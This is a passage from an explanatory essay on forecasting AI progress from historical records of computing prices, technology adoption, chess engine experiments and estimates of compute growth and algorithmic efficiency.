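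Researchers found the same bias outside artificial number series, in estimates of COVID-19 cases. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of known cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose almost in a straight line. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They were recalling recent news, not forecasting, which suggests that the bias also affects how people see past growth.

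People judge exponential change more accurately when the numbers are presented differently. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht series that shrank exponentially, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. The students made much smaller errors, and the best quarter were about right. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found less bias when people saw doubling times instead of daily growth rates. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that estimates were much more accurate on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. A writer who wants readers to understand the history of computing would therefore do better to give the falling cost of a fixed amount of arithmetic, or a doubling time, than to compare a phone with a Cray-2.

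This defence of the comparisons works for one kind of reader. In Korinek's figures, training compute doubles every six months. Over five years, that is ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold increase. Someone who accepts that rate and expects it to last five years, but still finds a thousandfold increase absurd, has made the mistake Wagenaar and Sagaria found. An example from the history of computers might well help this person.

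But correcting the mistake doesn't show how fast AI is improving. In the experiments on number series, the participants had the growth rate in front of them and only had to apply it. With AI, people disagree about the rate itself. If some measure of AI capability doubles every year, it grows about 1,000-fold in ten years, and if it doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold. A person with no bias would calculate both figures correctly and still not know which growth rate is right.

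The experiments also assumed that growth would continue. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but whether the trend will continue is one of the main things people dispute about AI. In real cases the assumption often fails. *Intuition and exponential growth* says that exponential models describe the adoption of new technologies for some periods. The forecaster of March 2006 who expected broadband to pass 100% of adults in two years understood exponential growth but wrongly assumed that it would continue.

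### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that 39% used it, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. About 20% of people used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one in 1981. The three economists repeated their survey in August 2025 and found that about 55% used generative AI.

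Some writers treat this speed as evidence that AI itself is advancing. Ian King, in a newsletter for investors from Banyan Hill, disputes the view that AI's biggest breakthroughs are in the past. He cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which also finds that generative AI is spreading faster than the PC or the internet did in their early years, and reports that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. King likens the present to when the internet and smartphones went mainstream. He also cites rising test scores, including a one-year jump from about 60% to nearly 100% on a set of software engineering problems. The scores are evidence about what AI can do, but the adoption figures add little to them, because a chatbot could keep gaining users for years without improving.

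In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading faster in a meaningful sense. The comparison by Bick, Blandin and Deming counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who works at a PC all day. Most people who used generative AI in 2024 did so only occasionally, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a PC was expensive, whereas trying a chatbot costs little or nothing.

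Cost and access probably explain much of the difference in speed. A household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to spend hundreds or thousands of dollars, and broadband could spread only as companies rebuilt their networks. When ChatGPT arrived, about 95% of American adults were already online, and they needed no new equipment to use it. Its rapid spread therefore depended partly on the earlier, slower adoption of the PC, the internet and the smartphone.

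The objection about depth of use still stands, but it has weakened somewhat since 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming later estimated that workers used generative AI for 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. More people were using AI, and they were using it more. But it still took up far less of the working day than the share of adults who use it might suggest.

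The starting dates in the comparison are also debatable. Hobbyists could buy personal computers several years before IBM sold one, so an earlier start date would make PC adoption look even slower. An earlier date for generative AI would make its adoption look slower too, since programmers and companies were using language models before ChatGPT. Generative AI adoption would probably still look faster after either change, but the exact ratio depends on which product counts as the first.

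Adoption could speed up AI progress, because customers pay for AI and developers can spend that money on chips and research. A forecaster might reasonably take this into account, but developers' revenue and spending measure the effect much more directly than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

### Solow's productivity paradox

A technology that improves quickly and spreads widely may still take a long time to change the economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity, measured as output per hour of work, had grown by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. It then grew by only about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s, while offices across the country were adopting computers. Economists call this Solow's productivity paradox.

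One explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. In the early 1990s computing equipment was only about 2% of American businesses' capital by value, so even very rapid improvement in computers could not add much to total output. The economic historian Paul David offered another explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared computers with electric motors. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s. Factory owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Often they did this only after the old factory wore out.

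Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, to nearly 3% a year for about a decade, and many economists attributed much of the increase to computers. Growth slowed again while smartphones and home broadband were becoming common.

On the cautious estimate above, arithmetic per dollar grew more than 500,000-fold between the Cray-2 of 1985 and the iPhone 17 of 2025, while output per hour in American business roughly doubled. A forecaster who expected the economy to improve as much as computers did would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

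The paradox does not support the view that AI itself is improving slowly. Chips kept improving at their usual pace throughout the 1970s and 1980s, when productivity growth was weak, so weak productivity growth today would be poor evidence that AI has stalled.

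## Long records of price and performance

Comparing the Cray-2 with the iPhone 17 gives only an average growth rate over forty years. Economists get a better record by choosing a fixed unit of performance, such as one calculation per second, and finding what it cost on many machines over many years.

### Quality-adjusted prices

When a product keeps improving, its price is a poor measure of progress. A quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed amount of performance. Suppose a computer costs $1,000 and does 100 calculations a second, and the next year's model costs $1,200 and does 300. The price of a computer has risen by 20%, but the price of 100 calculations a second has fallen by 60%, from $1,000 to $400.

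The result depends on what buyers want from the computer. Suppose the new model has only 1.2 times as much memory as the old one. A buyer who needs memory and nothing else pays 1.2 times the price for 1.2 times the memory, so for this buyer the quality-adjusted price has not moved. An economist who gives speed and memory equal weight could multiply the two gains and take the square root:

quality gain = √(3 × 1.2) ≈ 1.9

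Quality equal to the old machine's then costs $1,200 / 1.9, or about $630, a fall of 37%. The calculated price drop between the same two computers can therefore be 60%, 37% or zero. Government statisticians often set the weights by comparing the prices of many models with different features, a technique economists call the hedonic method.

### Computing costs since the nineteenth century

The longest careful record comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) gathers prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand arithmetic and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. He defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

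For mechanical calculators, Nordhaus mostly had to rely on how fast they could add. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as the same clerk without one. Many early machines couldn't multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their users multiplied by adding repeatedly.

Later machines used relays (switches worked by electromagnets), then vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. To compare them with hand calculation, he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec that needs only a few facts about each machine:

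computer power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator measures how much information each operation handles. It rises with word length (the size of the numbers the machine works on) and, more slowly, with memory. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A clerk with a pencil, a relay machine and a microprocessor all have values for these quantities, though the clerk's memory is a rough guess.

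Nordhaus also used a similar formula that Kenneth Knight of RAND had fitted to the actual performance of machines in the 1960s. For recent computers he used benchmark scores on tasks such as chess, word processing and simulating the weather. He linked the scales by rating machines against a reference machine, usually the VAX 11-780 of the 1970s, which was about 150 million times as powerful as hand calculation.

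Linking so many scales could have let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked the result. A colleague timed a Dell computer doing 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. From those times, Moravec's formula gives the Dell 470 billion times the power of hand calculation. The linked scales had given 410 billion, which is close considering that they span more than a century of changing machines and tests.

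The cost of a calculation included the machine's price, spread over its life, and an estimate of its running costs. After inflation, this cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nordhaus gives growth rates in natural logarithms, which are easier to add and divide than percentages. A price that falls by 45 log points in a year is divided by e^0.45, or about 1.57. The table converts his estimates for each period.

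| Period | Fall in price (log points a year) | Annual factor | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 1.01 | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.53 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 2.10 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.84 | 1.1 years |

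Comparing only the first and last years would give average growth of 21% a year, but growth was close to zero before the Second World War and rapid after it. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break at 1944, though it doesn't rule out the years on either side. The early data are rough, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. A simpler comparison of typical machines gives growth of about 1% to 5% a year before the 1940s, still far slower than the growth that followed.

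The record gives some support to Kurzweil's view that computing can keep getting cheaper after engineers replace the transistor. Prices were already falling by 45 log points a year when computers ran on vacuum tubes, a decade before Moore described his law. But prices didn't fall quickly during the decades of mechanical calculators. Nordhaus also couldn't explain why progress was slower in the 1970s, so anyone who uses this record to predict steady growth should allow for changes that nobody can explain even afterwards.

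### How much the choice of unit matters

Nordhaus's estimate of how fast computing per dollar grew depends on how he measures performance. Between 1992 and 2002, it grew by 62 log points a year on his index but by 52 on WorldBench, a test of everyday tasks on personal computers. Over ten years, that is a 490-fold gain on his index and a 180-fold gain on WorldBench.

Official statistics differ from Nordhaus's series even more. The US government's price index for personal computers, which uses the hedonic method, fell by about 29% a year from 1990 to 2004. His price of computer power fell by about 58% a year from 1990 to 2002. If both figures are treated as logarithmic rates, the official index falls 17-fold in ten years and his series falls more than 300-fold.

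He gives two reasons for the gap. The government's method was based on components and features, such as memory and disk drives, rather than the speed of the whole computer. Computers also came to include much besides the processor. In late 2005, a Dell computer that sold for $809 contained a processor worth $218, and the disk drives, ports, software and case were probably getting cheaper more slowly than the processor.

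The official index better shows what a household gets for its money. Nordhaus's measure is closer to what an AI developer buys, since training a model consists mostly of arithmetic, though developers also pay for memory and for connections between chips. *Progress of computing* (2023), a working paper that extends Nordhaus's approach to recent decades, also treats computation itself as what buyers value.

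Nordhaus thinks his figures are probably too low. No machine in 1900 could have simulated the weather at any reasonable price, so a price index based on today's tasks would have fallen even faster than his.

He also gives a reason to lower the estimate from the phone comparison. An IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. If the Cray-2 carried the same premium over ordinary computers, removing it would lower the estimated yearly growth in arithmetic per dollar from a factor of 1.51 to about 1.39. The true correction is probably smaller, because the Dell was two years newer.

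### The slowdown of Moore's law

In 2007 Nordhaus saw no sign that innovation in computing was slowing. Ten years later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked for a slowdown, using the rated speeds of graphics chips and a large collection of test results (Grace 2017). She found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but that a tenfold drop in price now took about twelve years. The amount of computing a dollar bought had been growing by a factor of about 1.78 a year, and was now growing by a factor of about 1.21.

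Grace found many conflicting numbers in the data. A chart that covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) can still show the right trend when each point is off by a factor of 1,000, but a chart of the last few years can't. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an extreme case, a chart in the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study whose scale seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. This error doesn't affect the growth rate, because it shifts every point by the same factor.

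Developments in chipmaking made a slowdown plausible. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* reports that transistor density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, about as Moore's law predicts. But according to Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, the cost per transistor began to level off after 2011, when chipmakers changed the transistor's shape, and Intel then moved from a two-year development cycle to a three-year one. The industry's research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, and the cost of an advanced factory rose to more than $10 billion.

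Chips can keep gaining transistors after the cost per transistor stops falling, as long as customers will pay more for each chip. The transistor counts in Harper's article could therefore keep climbing while price-performance improved more slowly. Computers can also improve without smaller transistors. Kressel, in a chapter for the OECD, expects the historical growth in transistor density to end but points out that other innovations still improve the performance and cost of electronic systems.

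### AI chips since 2023

The research group Epoch AI has more recent figures for the chips that AI developers use. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, Epoch divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them. Performance is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations therefore scores the same in either format, which avoids the problem that made the iPhone 12 look faster than the iPhone 17. But the method leaves out a gain for AI developers, who can often get more operations from the same chip by switching to shorter numbers.

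Growth over these three years was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips offered only about 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, while the newer GB300 offered 2.3 times as much as an H100. A forecaster would have expected near stagnation from the first half of the series alone and growth of about 100% a year from the second half alone.

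A longer comparison gives almost the same average as the three-year series. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in roughly nine years, or 49% a year. Grace's slower rate from 2017, extended over the same period, would have produced a gain of less than sixfold. Grace was not looking at AI chips in particular, so the finding may still have been right for the hardware it covered.

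Epoch's figures have some weaknesses. They use peak speeds, leave out the rest of the server, and mix two kinds of price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e looks more than twice as good per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 partly because its price leaves out a seller's profit.

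### Is computing typical?

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies. Transistors became cheaper by about 50 log points a year, computer memory by 45, hard disks by 58 and DNA sequencing by 84. Solar panels became cheaper by about 10 log points a year, cars by 8 and milk by 2. The median among the 53 technologies that clearly improved was about 7 log points a year. All four kinds of computer and electronic hardware on the list were among the five fastest.

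Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee covered many more technologies, though less directly. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, they divided 97% of the US patent system into 1,757 fields and estimated how fast performance improves in each. The slowest field, mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, improves by about 2% a year, and the fastest, a type of software for exchanging information, by 216%. More than 80% of the fields improve by less than 25% a year. MIT News gives the rate for computer chips as 36.5% in a chart and 42% in a quotation from Magee. Either figure puts chips in the fastest fifth.

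The three researchers predicted most of these rates from how central a field's patents are in the network of patents that cite one another. An earlier MIT study had measured progress in 30 fields, which hold less than 15% of US patents. Magee says the fields faster than chips mostly involve software and algorithms, but Singh says researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software. The predicted rates are therefore hardest to check for the fastest fields, where AI would probably belong.

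### Smil's objection and the choice of reference class

In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the energy researcher Vaclav Smil argues that unusually fast progress in electronics has misled people into expecting equally rapid progress in areas such as medicine, transport and energy. He finds that most technologies essential to modern life improve by only 1.5% to 3% a year. American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of indoor lighting rose by 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014, and that of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014.

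His most striking case is travel, where a fast trend stopped. Intercontinental speeds rose by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and have hardly changed since. Someone who extended the trend for another sixty years would have expected airliners to fly at more than 20,000 kilometres an hour.

Smil's figures are strong evidence against using phones to show that technology in general moves quickly. They are a weaker objection to using phones to argue about AI, which runs on computer chips and so arguably belongs near the fast end of the distribution. The disagreement is about the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws an expected rate. The choice greatly affects the forecast, since growth of 2% a year gives a 1.2-fold gain over ten years, while Epoch's 49% a year gives 54-fold. Robotics, which combines software with motors and metal,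 falls in between. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) quotes the patent study's rate of 18.5% a year for robotics, which would give about 5.5-fold.

The reply is right about chips, but AI developers also need electricity and buildings, which are closer to Smil's examples. Farmer and Lafond's discussion of coal power shows why it matters if one input is slow to get cheaper. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has had no long-run downward trend. Even if every other cost fell to zero, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as before. Electricity could limit AI in the same way if chips became cheap enough.

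### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when the way someone chooses cases favours one answer. Writers pick phones and computers for their comparisons because these improved so much. A writer who wanted to show that technology stagnates could just as easily pick airliners and use only accurate figures.

Using a much larger set of technologies can't fully avoid the problem. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used all the data they could find on 62 technologies, but each needed at least ten unbroken years of figures on both cost and production, so an invention that failed after three years could not have qualified.

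Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, corn and nuclear power, which became more expensive. This makes sense for a study of how improving technologies behave, but the researchers chose the cases using each complete record, including the years their test forecasts would try to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would fail to improve. The results therefore show how well trends continue in technologies that turned out to improve, and are weaker evidence of how often a promising technology stalls.

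### How well past trends predicted later prices

Both studies tested forecasts by hindcasting. The researchers picked a past date, made a forecast using only data from before that date, and compared the forecast with what happened next.

Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas for technological progress. A general version of Moore's law makes cost fall at a steady percentage rate over time, while Wright's law makes it fall with x, the total amount that manufacturers have ever produced:

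Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = C × x^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of the technologies also grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's law with exponent w predicts the same costs as Moore's law with a rate of decline a when w = a/g. A more complicated formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but made poor forecasts, so a close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

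Agreement between the two laws isn't strong confirmation either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

The difference between the laws could matter a great deal for AI chips. In Epoch's data, spending rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If chips improve because manufacturers make so many of them, as Wright's law suggests, progress would slow when the spending boom slows, and a forecast that only extends the trend over time would miss the slowdown.

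### The size of forecast errors

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost moves by a constant average amount, the drift, plus a random surprise:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift and n(t) is the surprise, whose standard deviation is σ. Surprises add up in this model. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, and nothing pulls the price back to the old trend line.

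To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and assumes that it will continue. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The future will bring τ new surprises, which add τσ² to the variance of the error. The estimate of the drift is also uncertain, with a variance of σ²/m, and the mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which adds τ²σ²/m. The total is:

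forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond, for example, report a drift of −0.50 and a σ of 0.24 for transistors. The middle forecast from these figures is that the price will fall by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, in five years. The table shows the range around this forecast, assuming the forecaster knows σ exactly.

| | 5 years of data | 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast variance | σ²(5 + 25/5) = 10σ² | σ²(5 + 25/40) ≈ 5.6σ² |
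| Standard deviation | about 3.2σ | about 2.4σ |
| 95% range for the fall in price | 2.7-fold to 54-fold | 4-fold to 37-fold |

Having eight times as much data reduces the standard deviation by only a quarter, because most of the remaining error comes from future surprises, which more data can't reduce. Long records help more with long forecasts. For a twenty-year forecast, the variance is 100σ² with five years of data and 30σ² with forty.

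The formula also partly supports two-point comparisons. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by averaging the yearly changes, which is the same as dividing the total change by the number of years, because the prices in between cancel out. If their model is right, a careful comparison of 1985 with 2025 estimates the average rate just as well as forty yearly prices would. But a forecaster needs the prices in between to estimate σ, and so to know how wrong the forecast might be. Those prices also show whether the drift was constant.

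Real errors are larger than the simple formula implies. A forecaster has to estimate σ from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated σ², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 with five years of data and about 1.05 with forty. A year of unusually fast progress also tends to be followed by another fast year, so surprises cancel out less often than if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the variance for forty years of data from 5.6σ² to about 9.7σ² and widens the 95% range for transistors to between about 3-fold and 53-fold.

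With that correction, the model matched what happened in about 6,400 test forecasts of up to twenty years. The forecasts improved with more past data, as expected if trends are fairly stable. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than the forecasts predicted, although for horizons of up to eleven years the difference could have been due to chance. Past trends are therefore useful evidence about future prices, as long as the forecast comes with a wide range.

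Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less predictably. The σ for milk is 0.02, compared with 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. If AI is one of the fast-improving technologies, a forecaster should expect faster progress but be less certain about its pace.

In Nordhaus's series, computing became roughly 1,700 times cheaper between 1985 and 1995. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have predicted that it would become about nine times cheaper. One who used the average rate since 1945 would have predicted 38 times, which was still too low by a factor of more than 40. Some of the measured price drop may come from changes in how Nordhaus measured performance, but both forecasts would have been far too low.

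Epoch's series covers less than three years, too short for Farmer and Lafond's method to give a finite expected error. If performance per dollar keeps growing at a rate within Epoch's 90% interval, it will increase 4.7- to 12.6-fold over five years. That covers only uncertainty about the past growth rate, so a realistic forecast would need a wider range to allow for future surprises.

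## How much of AI's improvement comes from hardware

Price records show roughly how fast chips improve. To forecast AI progress from them, a forecaster must also know how much AI improves when chips do, and how much of its progress has come from other sources. Chess is a good place to start, because anyone can still run an old program on a new machine or a new program on an old one.

### Chess programs on old and new machines

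Chess programs, like human players, have Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings, d, predicts the stronger side's average score per game, with a draw worth half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the blogger hippke (2021) tested two versions of Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, from 2013 and 2021. Over those eight years, good home processors became about eight times as fast at examining chess positions. The 2013 version gained 189 rating points when given eight times as much computing power. An independent rating list put the two versions 379 points apart, and the Stockfish team's own tests put them 631 apart. Dividing 189 by these gaps, hippke credited hardware with 30% to 50% of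 the improvement and software with the rest.

The top of that range is probably too high. Rating lists and test matches usually put programs on comparable machines, so the gaps of 379 and 631 points may already exclude most of the effect of hardware. Measuring progress in doublings of computing avoids this problem. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computing as the 2021 version to match it, which is five doublings, and faster processors supplied another three. Hardware contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, and slower games might give a different split.

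Over a longer period, software mattered more. On a rented modern server, hippke matched Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the mid-1990s, giving both the same time and memory. Rebel won none of the 1,911 games and drew 18, which implies a gap of about 941 Elo points. Stockfish's rating at that speed was 3630, so Rebel's was about 2689. Rebel's rating on a 1994 Pentium was 2415. About 200 times as much computing therefore added 274 points to Rebel's rating, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server.

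In an earlier experiment, hippke took Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, and repeatedly halved its thinking time until it was working at the speed of old home computers. The first halving lowered its rating by only 14 points, but later ones lowered it far more. hippke estimated that, on a home computer from 1994, the program would still have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him three years later.

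Extra computing power adds less and less to a chess program's strength, so the measured split between hardware and software depends on the level of play. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches to show this. In the first, the new program gets just enough computing power to beat the old program on the old machine, which might be 1% of the old machine's power. In the second, the old program gets just enough to beat the new program on the new machine, which might be 10,000 times the new machine's power. Better software would then be worth a factor of 100 by the first test and 10,000 by the second.

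In the Rebel experiment, Stockfish 13 needed only about 1/800 as much computing as Rebel to match Rebel's play on a modern machine. To match Stockfish at full strength, Rebel would need more than 800 times as much computing as Stockfish, and no amount would be enough if Rebel's rating levels off first.

### Computing power in five fields

Chess could be unusual. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power for chess and four other fields. In each one they fitted the same simple formula:

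performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

For each field, the table shows the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power (b) and the share of the variation in performance that computing power statistically accounts for.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts | error smaller by about 0.3°F | 73–94% |
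| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Under this formula, performance improves steadily only if computing grows exponentially. Adding the same amount of computing every year would produce smaller and smaller gains. Chess programs used 38% more computing each year on average, or about ten times as much every seven years. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, that growth would add about 34 points a year, close to the programs' actual improvement of 37.6 points a year.

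Some of these results rest on little data. The protein figure comes from five systems, because almost none of about 200 papers reported how much computing they used. The oil figure comes from one company, because the researchers dropped three others whose data were scarce or implausible.

The 88% for chess also seems to conflict with hippke's 23% to 50%, but the difference comes mainly from the method. Thompson and colleagues compared programs from different years, and those with more computing power were usually newer and better written too. A formula that contains only computing power counts those software gains as hardware gains. hippke kept the program the same and changed only the computing power. A tenfold increase then added about 120 points for Rebel and about 210 for the 2013 version of Stockfish, both less than the 242 points in the table.

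Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. Weather forecasters, for example, run a model for two hours instead of one and check whether its forecasts improve. These experiments are good evidence that computing causes progress, but they don't show how much of the historical progress it caused.

### Chips, budgets and longer runs

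For language models, the systems behind chatbots, Korinek's figures suggested that most of the growth in training compute came from spending. Newer figures allow a more exact split. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The last two figures should multiply to give the first, and they nearly do:

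3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so they can divide the growth between its causes:

share from cheaper computing = ln 1.49 / ln 5 ≈ 25%

Larger budgets accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in compute. The exact share is uncertain, partly because the chip trend starts three years later than the compute trend. The share from cheaper computing ranges from about 19% to 32% across Epoch's 90% interval for the chip trend.

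Epoch AI has also divided the growth in training compute by physical cause instead of by money. In its data since 2018, the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69-fold, and the length of a run 1.53-fold, which together give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Direct measurement for the same period gives 4.17-fold, and Epoch attributes the difference to missing data for some models. In this breakdown, faster chips supplied about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%.

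Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon. If a run takes too long, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can still finish with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs of more than about nine months uneconomic, and that leading models will reach the limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and the other two trends continued, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year. Developers might make up the difference by paying for more chips.

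So far developers have kept spending more on computing. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That total includes running models as well as training them.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Developers also get more out of each operation. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. If a model from 2025 needs a third of the compute that an equally good model needed in 2024, its compute efficiency has tripled. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in compute itself:

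effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency grows roughly two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI (2026)* estimates that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year, and calls this estimate conservative. If that is right, cheaper chips account for only about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

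Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually measure how much AI improved, work out how much of the improvement extra compute can explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* compares this with the Solow residual, which economists use to measure technical progress. It is the growth in output that extra workers and machines can't explain. The residual also includes the effects of anything the researcher failed to measure.

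One approach is to track, year by year, the least compute used to reach a fixed result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. By their count, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved only about 11-fold in the same period.

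In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a formula relating performance, compute and date to hundreds of language models, and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. But some developers have better methods and data than others, and the best ones may also spend more on compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called this potentially quite a devastating rebuttal.

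### Methods that work better at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular methods to see whether these could account for a 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms. Most of the methods saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the changes they tested cut compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested methods still left the total saving below 100-fold.

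They found most of the missing progress in two changes that save more compute as models get larger. The first was the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The second was the switch from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule that better divides a given amount of compute between a larger model and more training text.

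A little algebra shows how a gain can depend on scale. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls as compute, C, increases:

old method: error = a × C^(−p)

new method: error = b × C^(−q)

The old method needs some larger amount of compute, C′, to match the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives the saving:

C′ / C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

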